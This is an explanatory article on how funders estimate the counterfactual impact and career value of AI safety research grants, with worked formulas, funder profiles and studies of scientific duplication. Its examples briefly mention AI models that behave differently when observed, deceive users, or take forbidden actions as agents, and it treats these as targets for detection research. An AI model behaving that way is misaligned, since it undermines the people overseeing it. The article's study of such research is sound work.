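# Assessing the Counterfactual Impact and Career Benefits of AI Safety Research Projects

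## What is an impact estimate for a safety project, and who makes one?

AI safety research aims to reduce the chance of serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or a system's pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Technical researchers study the inner workings of models, build tests for dangerous behaviour, and design training methods that make such behaviour rarer or easier to catch. Governance researchers work on the laws, standards and company policies under which people develop AI. Universities, governments and AI companies employ many of these researchers. Philanthropic grants, often small and often made to individuals, fund much of the rest of the work.

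Before a funder makes a grant for a safety project, somebody has to judge what the project would achieve. An impact estimate is an explicit judgement of how much the project would reduce the risk from AI, compared with what would happen without it. The estimate can be a number, a score, a place in a ranking or a paragraph of reasoning.

Most of the projects are modest. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants from 2017 until this year, once gave applicants the example of a person who spends a few months on an open problem in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to) and writes some blog posts. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives similar examples in *Career development and transition funding*, including a recent physics PhD who wants six months to study machine learning and try some projects in interpretability,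 the study of what goes on inside a model. Other grants pay for a newcomer to spend some months in a fellowship under an experienced mentor, or cover a small team's salaries and computing bills.

### The world with the project and the world without it

The standard definition is a subtraction. Sempere, in *Shapley values*, writes it for any agent; applied to a project it reads:

$$\text{Counterfactual impact} = V(\text{world with the project}) - V(\text{world without the project})$$

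Here V is the value of everything the estimator cares about, which for a safety project is mainly a lower risk of catastrophe. Gross impact is everything good that followed the project, including what would have happened anyway, so it can differ greatly from counterfactual impact.

In an invented example, a software engineer asks for $50,000 to spend six months building a test that detects when a model behaves differently under observation. If the test works, AI companies will adopt it, which would be worth 10 units of value. Without the grant, a second team would release a cruder test worth 6 units, and the engineer would stay in their current job and write a small safety tool in the evenings, worth 1 unit. If the engineer's test is already in use, the second team's test adds nothing. So if the project succeeds, its gross impact is 10 units and its counterfactual impact is 10 − (6 + 1) =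 3 units.

It may also fail. Suppose it has a 30% chance of success:

| Outcome | Chance | World with the grant | World without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test works | 30% | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| The test fails | 70% | 6 | 7 | −1 |

The second row is negative because the companies still get the second team's test but nobody writes the evening tool. Weighting each row by its probability gives an expected counterfactual impact of 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 units. The expected gross impact is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, fifteen times as much. A reader could take the larger figure from the engineer's application even if everything in it were true.

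The difference can vanish altogether. Sempere's example is the calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Had either man never lived, the other would still have invented it, so the counterfactual impact of each is zero, although the gross impact of the calculus is enormous. (Sempere takes this as a reason to prefer Shapley values, a rule for dividing joint results which would credit each man with half.)

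An impact estimate also depends on whether one imagines removing the researcher, the project or only the grant, since a determined applicant may go ahead on savings. Bryce Cai, a past grantee of Coefficient Giving, received money for three to six months of transition into technical safety research. During that time he interned at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, where he built a set of tests of how well AI agents can use biological software to design proteins. He now works there full-time. A gross estimate would credit the grant with his career in the field, whereas Cai estimates that without the money he would have entered the field several months later. This is his guess about his own life, and the funder that paid him chose to publish it, but it is an estimate of the grant's counterfactual impact, which is much smaller than the gross estimate.

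### Three benefits in one application

An application usually mixes three kinds of benefit.

The direct value of the research is how much its output lowers risk, for example through a test that companies use or a paper that changes how a model is trained. This may be close to zero for a newcomer's six-month project, and people don't expect much direct value from a master's degree.

The second benefit is the future value of a better career. The engineer whose test failed still knows more about AI models than before and may do better research for decades. Such gains in skills, contacts, credentials and reputation are called career capital. To compare career capital with research output, some estimators measure both in quality-adjusted research years, each equal to one year of work by a researcher of reference quality. As with the first benefit, estimators need to subtract what would have happened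 without the project, because people would also have learned things in other jobs.

The applicant also benefits privately, through a salary, a degree, a respected name on a CV, or relief from worry. Cai said that the grant "took a large weight off" his back. These benefits are good for the applicant, but they do not by themselves reduce risk, and for the funder the salary is the cost of the project. If the engineer spends the six months well and then takes a better-paid job in online advertising, the engineer keeps all of the private benefit, but the safety benefit of the training is lost.

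Private benefits can still matter as a means to research. EA Funds, which runs several pooled charitable funds, points out that applicants who cannot get funding in time may take a safer option, such as a PhD or a secure but less useful job. For these applicants, the salary makes the research possible, and its effect is already included in the direct value and the career value. Adding it as a separate benefit would count it twice.

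In its criteria for career grants, Coefficient Giving makes much the same distinction between career capital and its purpose. It wants applicants to explain both what career paths might open up for them and how entering those paths could reduce catastrophic risk.

### Why nobody can observe the result

In some fields, the subtraction is close to something people can count. Sempere imagines a charity that sends vaccination reminders in an Indian state of 10 million people and raises the vaccination rate from 30% to 35%. The figures are made up, but in a real case clinics would have records of the half million extra vaccinations, and a trial could send reminders to some districts and not others.

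There is no such count for a safety project. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.999%. We would see only one outcome, and it couldn't show whether the project was worth doing, because a catastrophe was unlikely even without the project and could still happen despite a worthwhile one. Even an experimenter who could rerun history would need about 14 billion runs with the project, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The starting figure of 10% is also disputed, so two estimators who agree about everything the project would do can still disagree about what it is worth.

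Every estimate therefore rests on proxies, which are observable things believed to go along with lower risk. Coefficient Giving's accounts of four past grantees include several common ones: papers written, a benchmark that other researchers cite, and jobs at places such as the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI. These proxies are reasonable, but a widely cited benchmark lowers risk only if somebody builds or releases a model differently because of it, and a job in the field lowers risk only if the person does better work there than the next candidate would have done. The funder also picked these four grantees for its own website, so they are weak evidence about the typical grant.

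EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to bring little or no return, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. If that is right, the average output of a few dozen grants is a poor guide to the value of the whole programme, because most of the value may come from one grant, which the sample may or may not include.

### Who does the estimating in late 2026

The people who make these judgements changed this year. In August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it was closing. By EA Funds' count, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each on average. An investigator weighed each application's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave it a score. The fund relied mostly on part-time grantmakers who spent the bulk of their time doing safety work themselves. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds,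 and a New AI Fund*, one of the outgoing managers gives several reasons for stopping: other funders now cover much of the same ground, the managers have other work they consider more valuable, and unusual grants had created legal friction with the charity that houses the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance is to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor.

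That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team instead of part-time judges. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The fund plans to publish quarterly reports on what it supports and why, but has no track record yet.

Coefficient Giving works on a much larger scale. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of a placement with the team that the MATS research fellowship offers. Coefficient Giving intends to support every career grant application that clears its general funding bar, the minimum value per dollar it accepts, and sets no target number of these grants.

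The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises funding rounds in which recommenders, mostly outside experts, advise the investor Jaan Tallinn on where to give. It expects its 2026 rounds to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Independent researchers can apply only through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on their behalf.

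A newer platform separates judging from funding more openly. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a system where evaluators rank projects in the order in which they would fund them, and funders choose which evaluators to follow and how far. Habryka expected $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with Tallinn again among the funders and recommendations due around 22 October. Evaluators receive 2% of the money allocated on their advice. He tells them to plan on at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each later quarter. They may keep to their own specialities, which gives them more time per application. An evaluator who spread 50 hours over 300 applications would have ten minutes for each.

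Manifund, another platform, gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who can make grants on their own judgement. *Find funding fast*, a post by one of its organisers, describes a new $1 million round with three of these regrantors as first reviewers. It also describes a separate scheme by the researcher Leo Gao, who had already made ten grants of $10,000 each. Governments fund safety research too. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has run grant programmes, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body for high-risk research, takes applications.

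Hardly anyone checks the work of the people who make impact estimates. Giving What We Can assesses charitable funds for donors. It had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund at Longview Philanthropy for its advice on catastrophic risks, but both are closing. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can reports that it approached eight possible replacements this year and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. It plans to assess the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027.

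### What applicants have to write

Funders get the information for their estimates from short application forms. Coefficient Giving's career programme allows 250 words for the proposal and 250 for a personal statement, and also asks for a short budget, a CV and answers to some further questions. It explicitly considers the counterfactual, looking for applicants who cannot otherwise find enough money or whose other funding has serious conditions attached. It may turn down promising people who have equivalent support elsewhere. Grantees must report other income they receive during the grant.

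The Survival and Flourishing Fund went into more detail in its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form for organisations that it has since replaced. Applicants had one to three sentences to explain their plan to improve humanity's long-term prospects. They then had to list the other funders they were approaching and roughly how likely each was to agree, as well as the funders who had already refused them and their guess at why. An optional question covered past supporters who had stopped or reduced their funding. The fund didn't directly ask what applicants would do if it gave them nothing, but it did ask how their plans would change if it gave, say, half of the requested amount. The closed Long-Term Future Fund's form had a section headed "Alternatives to funding", according to the grants directory Grantable.

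These questions are mostly about whether the project would go ahead without the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's short form had no question about whether another group would do the same work, so evaluators who wanted to know that had to find out themselves. Funders also do not necessarily want applicants to estimate impact numerically. Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, tells applicants to a neighbouring programme on health and economic growth that they need not quantify their impact as the funder does, but that the funder is unlikely to support research without a clear path to impact.

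Asking applicants for a path to impact can also change the project. *Grant applications and grand narratives* describes an application to Lightspeed Grants, an earlier funding programme, for money to review the literature on stimulants. The questions led the applicant to add a plan for a testing protocol that would let individuals tailor their own medication. The applicant had no wish to develop the protocol and cut the plan before submitting. This is one person's experience with one form, but Habryka describes the same pressure from the funders' side, saying that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively and that evaluation often becomes adversarial as a result.

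## How could a research result lower the risk from AI?

A funder who asks for a path to impact wants a theory of change, which states the steps from a project's output to a reduction in risk. One way to estimate the project's impact is to assign each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. The other common method leaves out the project's details. The estimator assumes that a given amount of research across the whole field lowers the risk by a given amount, then calculates how much one more year of research would lower it. The two estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so each is a useful check on the other.

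### Multiplying the steps

Take an invented project in which a researcher spends six months on a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. To prevent a catastrophe, the method has to work as the paper claims. It also has to work on the much more capable systems that could cause a catastrophe, the developers of those systems have to adopt it, and their adopting it has to change what happens. In symbols:

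$$P(\text{prevents}) = P(\text{correct}) \times P(\text{applies} \mid \text{correct}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{correct, applies}) \times P(\text{changes outcome} \mid \text{all of these})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". With made-up probabilities, the chain looks like this:

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Left out of 1,000 such projects |
|---|---|---|
| The result is correct | 70% | 700 |
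| It applies to the systems that matter | 30% | 210 |
| Developers adopt it | 20% | 42 |
| Adoption prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened | 0.1% | 0.042 |

The product is 0.000042, so the project lowers the risk of catastrophe by 42 in a million.

Now suppose the researcher has friends at an AI company and puts the probability of adoption at 80%. The result quadruples to 168 in a million, even if the other three probabilities were estimated carefully. Slight optimism about all four has a similar effect. Multiplying each by 1.3 (70% becomes 91%, 30% becomes 39%, and so on) nearly triples the product.

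The smallest probabilities need the most careful estimates. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of correctness raises the product by a seventh, while adding ten to the probability of adoption raises it by half. At the last step, 0.1% and 1% both sound like "very unlikely", but the choice between them changes the answer tenfold. There is also the least evidence about this step, because no one has yet seen a safety method avert an AI catastrophe.

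Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose developers adopt about 8% of all methods of this kind. Entering 8% in the adoption row would give an estimate of 17 in a million, which is too low, because the 8% includes methods that don't work, and developers can sometimes avoid those. The adoption rate for methods that do work could well be 20%.

Splitting the chain from a research result to lower risk into more steps also tends to reduce the estimated overall probability, even when the estimator has learned nothing new, because people seldom give any step a probability as high as 99%. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%.

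A chain also covers only one route. The detection method might help without any developer adopting it, for instance if a regulator used it or another researcher built something better on it. Estimates of the risk itself have the same problem. The *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, written in 2021 for what is now Coefficient Giving, gives roughly a 5% chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by 2070 from scenarios that meet six conditions. Rob Bensinger pointed out in a comment that the report treats this as roughly the total probability of existential catastrophe. The two are equal only if other routes to catastrophe contribute almost nothing.

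### One more year of research in a whole field

The field-level method needs no story about any particular result. Suppose the whole field has put in N₀ years of research and the risk stands at R₀. Suppose also that each doubling of this cumulative effort cuts the risk by a fraction r. After N years in total, the risk is

$$R(N) = R_0 \times (1-r)^{\log_2(N/N_0)}$$

With r = 5%, a risk of 10% falls to 9.5% after one doubling and to about 9.0% after two.

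One reason to think in doublings is that nobody knows how much research it would take to make advanced AI safe. It could be a few thousand years of work or a few million. The formula follows if each doubling has the same chance, r, of reaching the required amount, given that earlier ones fell short.

To find the value of one extra year, subtract the risk after N + 1 years from the risk after N:

$$R(N) - R(N+1) = R(N)\left[1 - (1-r)^{\log_2(1+1/N)}\right] \approx R(N) \times \frac{k}{N}, \qquad k = \frac{-\ln(1-r)}{\ln 2}$$

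The approximation holds because log₂(1 + 1/N) is approximately 1/(N ln 2) when N is large. For r = 5%, k is about 0.074. The estimator no longer includes the starting point N₀, so it requires only today's risk, the field's total effort and r.

The value of a year of research is inversely proportional to N. A year is worth about half as much in a field with 30,000 years of past research as in one with 15,000, because the same r per doubling is spread over twice as many years. The formula gives the same value for every year of average work, so an estimator has to judge separately whether a particular project is worth five average years, or none.

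### A calculator for one career

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used the idea of risk per doubling to decide whether to do safety research or start a company and give away the profits. Then a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, he built a calculator with an AI model's help and tried to keep every input modest, hoping to find a minimum value for the research career.

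He put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% and r at 5%. His career would start in 2029 and end when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) arrived around 2033, leaving 3.6 working years. He counted the first two years at 0.30 of an average researcher's output and the rest at 0.70, for a total of about 1.7 quality-adjusted research years out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field. He then kept only 30% of the effect, which he described as "a judgment call", because someone equally good might otherwise fill the post.

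Hazem estimated that about 90 billion people are at stake, most of them not yet born. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, the expected number of future people is 3.3 billion / 0.02 = 165 billion. He halved this because a catastrophe might not be permanent. Adding the 8 billion people now alive gives about 90 billion. He valued each life at $4,000, roughly what it costs to save one through the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

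Putting these inputs through the formula above gives:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk removed | 1.7 × 0.074 / 15,000 | 8.4 in a million |
| Fall in the risk itself | × 0.75% | 6.3 in 100 million |
| After allowing for a replacement | × 30% | 1.9 in 100 million |
| Expected lives | × 90 billion | about 1,700 |
| Equivalent donations | × $4,000 | about $6.8 million |

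Hazem's published total is $13.6 million, twice the figure calculated here. The calculation here counts what an extra 1.7 years add to the work of everyone else. The spreadsheet may credit the researcher differently, for example by giving each year of work an equal share of what the whole field achieves. If the 15,000 years included three doublings, an equal share would be about $13 million. It is larger than the marginal figure because early work achieves more than late work in this model. Whether or not this explains the gap, a person deciding whether to join the field should use the smaller, marginal figure.

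Hazem's main estimate is $5.1 million a year. He spreads the total over the 3.6 years, after adjusting for the chance that advanced AI would soon make ordinary donations less valuable.

The figure that matters most here is r, and nobody has measured it. Hazem took his 5% from the low end of a range of 5% to 10% that a commenter had suggested under an earlier post on the same question, and he says that he could find no empirical basis for it. With everything else held fixed, the hand calculation moves like this:

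| Cut in risk per doubling (r) | Expected lives | Equivalent donations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33 | $0.13 million |
| 1% | 330 | $1.3 million |
| 3% | 1,000 | $4.0 million |
| 5% | 1,700 | $6.8 million |
| 10% | 3,500 | $14 million |

Hazem mistakenly writes in the post that lowering r to 3% reduces his $5.1 million a year to $1 million. In the doubling model, the figure would fall to about $3 million, and reaching $1 million would require an r of about 1%.

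The 0.75% was also a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but a member of the group told him that its 2022 estimate was 25%. In May 2026 he added a correction, saying that other numbers in the post were probably wrong as well and that he now endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. He also cites a forecasting tournament in which 89 people with excellent forecasting records put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and 80 specialists put it at 3%. Inputs that serious people defend give results ranging from about 170 lives (0.38% with r = 1%) to about 116,000 (25% with r = 10%).

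Hazem's estimate may not be the minimum he intended, because it is a product, and one factor close to zero makes the whole estimate small. He argues that a sceptic would have to hold many unusual beliefs at once to reject it, such as that the risk is very low, the research is useless and civilisation is fragile. But a reader who thinks that today's research will not apply to future systems can accept all of his other numbers and still conclude that the career is worth very little. Counting only people now alive also lowers the estimate, to about 150 lives or $600,000 for the whole career.

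The field-level formula is more useful as a check on the chain. With a 10% risk, r = 5% and 15,000 years of research, one average year lowers the risk by 0.10 × 0.074 / 15,000, or about 0.5 in a million. The chain for the detection method gave 42 in a million for six months' work, as much as 85 average years. If every half-year of the field's research did equally well, the total reduction would be 126 percentage points, which is impossible because the whole risk is only 10 percentage points.

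None of the four probabilities in that chain looked too high. The 0.1% at the end meant only that adoption would cut the risk from 10% to 9.9%. Some projects may be worth 85 average years, but an estimator who gets such answers for most applications is overestimating something.

### When research makes things worse

This section has so far assumed that a project can't do harm. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, allows for harm in its 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The user gives a range for each uncertain quantity. The program draws 150,000 random combinations of values from these ranges and, for each one, randomly determines whether the project helps, does nothing or backfires.

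One of the built-in examples is a small project on AI misalignment. According to Mo Putera, who commented on Hazem's post, the default settings give it a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. Out of 1,000 such projects, about 25 would help and 11 would do harm. If harms and benefits were the same size, the harms would cancel 43% of the expected benefit. Putera also lists a 30% rise in the probability of extinction if the project backfires. This probably means that the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been, in which case the harms would cancel only 13%. At odds of 70 to 30, the project would do more harm than good on average if the typical harm were more than 2.3 times the typical benefit.

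Another commenter quotes an estimate that the benefit is a reduction in existential risk of between 1 and 55 in a million, which he thinks is much too low. He also thinks the estimate is too low in a larger example, where more than $8 billion buys about a 3% chance of success. A member of Rethink Priorities' team replied that if the technical problems are very hard, no amount of money may be enough to solve them, and if they are easy, the money is unnecessary. If their difficulty is somewhere in between, getting developers and governments to use the solutions would still be "extremely daunting".

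These numbers are placeholders. The team had hoped to set defaults that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion, but could not agree on them, and now advises users to put "very little trust" in the numbers. Rethink Priorities included harm because it thought that, for some kinds of work, any project able to reduce the risk could also raise it, and it gave AI projects a "nontrivial chance" of raising the risk.

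The simulations also show that the sign of the average is hard to determine. When the model covers the far future, 150,000 samples are too few. The average is positive on one run and negative on the next, and it settles only after billions of samples. A few samples with enormous future populations outweigh all the others, and if the project backfires in the largest of these, the average is negative. The program also draws each quantity independently. Rethink Priorities warns that the expected value could be "massively negative" if projects tended to backfire in the futures where humanity would otherwise have spread fastest through space.

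Safety research might do harm in several ways, one of which is speeding up AI development. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. This brings in revenue and investment, which leaves less time before more dangerous systems arrive. Michael Dickens, another commenter on Hazem's post, believes that much past safety research was harmful for this reason, and that researchers should have done more theoretical work with no direct commercial use.

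Companies want reliable products, so they might soon have developed the technique themselves. In that case, the researcher's work did less harm but also less good, because any safety the technique brings would have come soon anyway. Someone estimating the work's impact therefore has to discount the benefit as well as the harm.

Research can also lead a developer to release a system that it would otherwise have held back. *When is AI safety research harmful* accepts that safety work very likely reduces existential risk once a powerful system is in use, but raises a concern about the decision to use it. Developers would not suffer all the harm from a catastrophe, so they will tolerate more risk than is good for everyone else, and safety research may reduce the risk just enough for them to go ahead.

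Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer releases any system whose risk is below 10%. Without the research, the system would carry a 15% risk, so the developer would wait for a better design with a 5% risk. With the research, the risk is 9% and the developer releases the system at once, so the research has raised the risk from 5% to 9%. But if commercial pressure would have led the developer to release the 15% system anyway, the research has lowered the risk from 15% to 9%. With these numbers, the research does harm on average if the chance that the developer would have waited is above 60%. The argument that the research does harm therefore depends on how developers make release decisions, and it is weakest where they pay little attention to risk.

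False assurance is a simpler version of the same problem. If a developer wrongly believes that the detection method works on advanced models, the developer may release a system they would have held back after more cautious testing, even though the actual risk may not have fallen at all.

Research can also draw effort away from better work. Dickens suspects that experiments on current models crowd out long-term research that would matter more for much more capable systems, though he is less sure of this. In his own comment on the post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further. He thinks that even worthless research is harmful, because it takes up attention, and that researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope. He also thinks it is easy to have a large effect on the world through AI but difficult to make that effect positive. He gives no evidence for this in the comment.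 His claim that worthless research is always harmful seems too strong when applied to a blog post that hardly anyone reads, but it is more plausible for a large programme that employs people who would otherwise do something useful.

Hazem had not considered harm and suggested a simple way to include it, which is to give safety research a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average is then a cut of 8%, so including harm reduces the value by only a fifth. But the 90% is a guess, and the odds for a single project could be much better or worse than for the field. Dickens replied that adjusting the inputs matters less than having a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it.

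People in the field disagree about how a research result could lower the risk from AI. A commenter on *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, which tries to estimate the value of one researcher's work, expects some people's work to be net negative but adds that "everyone seems to disagree on whose work exactly". A funder who relies on one adviser to judge whether research helps or harms may therefore reject a project that another adviser would rank first.

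### Papers, citations and adoption

The usual proxies, such as publications, are evidence about the earlier steps from research to lower risk. A published paper shows that the researcher finished something, and if reviewers checked it, that is some evidence that the result is correct. It is little evidence of whether the result applies to future systems. A count of papers is even less informative, since it ranks five minor papers above one important one.

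Hazem's calculator relies on such a count. His 0.30 for a new researcher comes from Kyvik's 1989 study of Norwegian universities, in which the less prolific half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, or 0.30 of the average per person. Hazem assumed that beginners belong in this half, but the passage he quotes describes tenured faculty. Its figures measure output and don't link another paper to a lower risk. Paper counts also miss work that a researcher has good reason not to publish, such as a private report to a company on how to defeat its safeguards.

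Citations show that other researchers noticed the work, but they may have cited it to point out a mistake rather than because they sometimes build on it. Citation counts also depend heavily on the size of the audience. A method that improves commercial models will be cited by the many people who work on them, while an equally good paper on a problem that only future systems will have may get few citations. If Dickens is right about acceleration, some of the most cited safety papers could be among the most harmful.

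Adoption by a developer is much closer to the outcome. In the invented chain, 210 of 1,000 projects produce a method that is correct and applies to the systems that matter, and developers adopt 42 of these. If developers also mistakenly adopt 5% of the other 790 methods, which are unsound for the purpose, that adds about 40 and brings the overall adoption rate to 8%. Learning that a developer has adopted a method therefore raises the chance that it is sound from 21% to about 51%, and raises the estimated benefit twelvefold, from 42 to about 500 in a million. But there is still an almost even chance that the developer is relying on a method that will fail when it matters, and the 500 does not yet subtract any harm from false assurance.

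A developer that adopts a test may run it once and mention it in a report, or may run it before every release and delay the release if the model fails. Only the second use can change the outcome, so the most useful evidence is a specific decision that went differently because of the research result, and an evaluator can ask for an example of one.

Scores on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks for models, can rise merely because models have become more capable, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that risk has fallen. For example, scores on a test of whether models answer factual questions truthfully will rise as models learn more facts, even if the models are no less likely to deceive. A researcher can check for this by running many models on both the safety benchmark and a set of general capability tests. If the two sets of scores are almost perfectly correlated,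 the safety benchmark adds little information, and a developer could report ordinary commercial progress as progress on safety. A weak correlation is more encouraging, but it may also mean that the benchmark is noisy, so the researcher still has to show that its scores predict how models behave in use.

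## Would someone else have produced the result anyway?

If the researcher in the last section had never built a deception detector, another group would probably have built one within a few years. Without a given project, the same result usually comes later. Some funders already assume this when they estimate impact. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) explains that the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, assumes its medical research grants let researchers develop a technology sooner than they eventually would have anyway.

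### What an earlier date is worth

An early result is useful only if somebody needs it before the later version would have arrived. In the speed-up model,

$$\text{Value} = B \times P(t_{\text{early}} \le T < t_{\text{late}})$$

Here B is the benefit of having the result when it is needed, and T is the unknown time when that happens. The other two dates are when the result arrives with the project and when it would arrive without it.

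In a hypothetical example, a government must decide whether AI agents may run parts of its electricity network. A researcher offers to build a test set that measures how often such agents take forbidden actions. The researcher would deliver it in month 9, and others would deliver an equally good one in month 24. The decision is equally likely to come at any point in the next 60 months.

| When the decision comes | Chance | With the project | Without it |
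|---|---|---|---|
| Before month 9 | 15% | No test set | No test set |
| Months 9 to 24 | 25% | Test set | No test set |
| After month 24 | 60% | Test set | Test set |

The project matters only in the middle row, which has a probability of 15/60 = 25%. If a test set would improve the decision by 8 units of value, the project's expected value is 25% × 8 = 2 units.

The answer depends on both the 15 months gained and when the government is likely to decide. If it is sure to decide within 30 months, the probability doubles to 50%. If it can't decide before month 24, the project adds nothing. Delivering in month 15 instead of month 9 also reduces the project's value by 40%.

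Two of the assumptions may make the project look worse than it is. The first is that the other test set would be equally good. If it were only 60% as useful, the researcher's version would still add 40% of B in the bottom row, and the total would rise from 0.25B to 0.25B + 0.6 × 0.4B = 0.49B. The second is that somebody else would certainly build one. If there is a 20% chance that nobody else does so within the 60 months, and the two test sets would be equally good, the researcher's version matters with probability 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 85% = 37%.

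If a result brings a steady benefit each year, the estimator can multiply that benefit by the number of years gained. Open Philanthropy did this for a trial of a cheap cholesterol drug as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. It valued the treatment at 54 billion of its own units of benefit a year, put the chance of success at 40% and the full cost at $7 million, and assumed a speed-up of one year. That comes to about 3,000 units per dollar.

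More than a year after making the grant, the staff preferred different values for three inputs: a 30% chance of success, 18 years until wide use instead of 8, and a speed-up of about three years. They revised the speed-up because the work had few other possible funders and they had backed the lead researcher before his most promising results came out. This was the biggest correction, and the trial could never have measured the speed-up. If cases keep falling by 2% a year, as the original calculation assumed, the three changes nearly double the estimate, to about 5,700 units per dollar.

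### How often scientists duplicate each other

Newton and Leibniz are the standard example of duplication. In 1922 Ogburn and Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries that more than one person had made independently, and the sociologist Robert Merton had assembled 264 by 1961, according to the economist Carolyn Stein. But these lists can't show how common duplication is, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that tried to count both kinds.

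In Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said that this had already happened to their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, the 1.2% implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. This is consistent with the 63% figure, since a scientist who runs 40 projects at 2.5% risk each has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

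The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database, where it stays secret until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for races, in which a team deposited the same or a very similar protein before a rival's structure became public. They found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. About 5% of projects were in a race, and about 2.5% lost one.

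Other methods give similar or lower figures. Painter and colleagues looked at 3,488 technical words that entered evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use, and found that 5.6% of them first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is nearer the truth, because some of those papers had the same author. The rate for patents is far lower, at about 0.02%. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. Clancy compares these with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012, because a decision takes a few years.

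Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody does so within 20 years. The same reasoning can replace the fixed date of month 24 in the test-set example with a constant yearly chance that someone else delivers:

| Chance per year that someone else delivers | Chance that the project matters |
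|---|---|
| 2.5% | 79% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 16% |

At the rate found in the duplication studies, the test set would matter about three times as often as in the original example. But an assessor should hesitate to use 2.5% for a safety project, because Hill and Stein counted only teams that had finished nearly identical work at nearly the same time. They chose proteins because each has one right answer. They contrast this with economics, where two papers on the same question may use such different methods that neither replaces the other. Safety research is closer to economics in this respect. Two test sets for forbidden actions might share no questions, so a study of duplication would not count them, but a government that had one might still have little use for the other.

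Projects also differ widely from the average. In the protein data, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and scientists crowded into proteins that looked likely to bring citations. If an important idea has a 10% yearly chance of duplication instead of 2% to 3%, the chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that someone else would probably discover ideas that look important in advance, but may not discover those whose importance shows only later. This is a problem for funders who ask for a clear path to impact, because a path that is obvious from a 250-word proposal is probably obvious to other researchers too.

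Researchers are also poor judges of their own risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submission and publication. The average estimate was 27%, but the observed rate was about 3%. Grant applicants, however, have an incentive to claim that no one else is working on their problem, so an assessor can't simply adjust their estimates downward.

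### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

*Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, began with the suggestion that researchers who want a large counterfactual impact should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. The contributors didn't agree on many cases. Some named Einstein, but others pointed out that he himself considered special relativity "ripe for discovery in 1905". General relativity was a stronger candidate, because it needed mathematics that few physicists knew. Watson and Crick had competitors who were perhaps a year behind them on the structure of DNA.

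Logical induction may be an example from AI safety research of a result that nobody else would have produced soon. It is a procedure, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A contributor who had looked at the earlier work judged that nobody else was close to producing it.

A discovery can come decades early and still change little. Gregor Mendel worked out the laws of inheritance, but other scientists ignored them until several people rediscovered them decades later. One contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* concludes that Mendel got the credit without having much counterfactual impact. In the speed-up model, the early date should therefore be when somebody can and would use the result, which may be long after publication. For example, if no developer reads a safety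 paper for two years, the paper loses two years of its head start.

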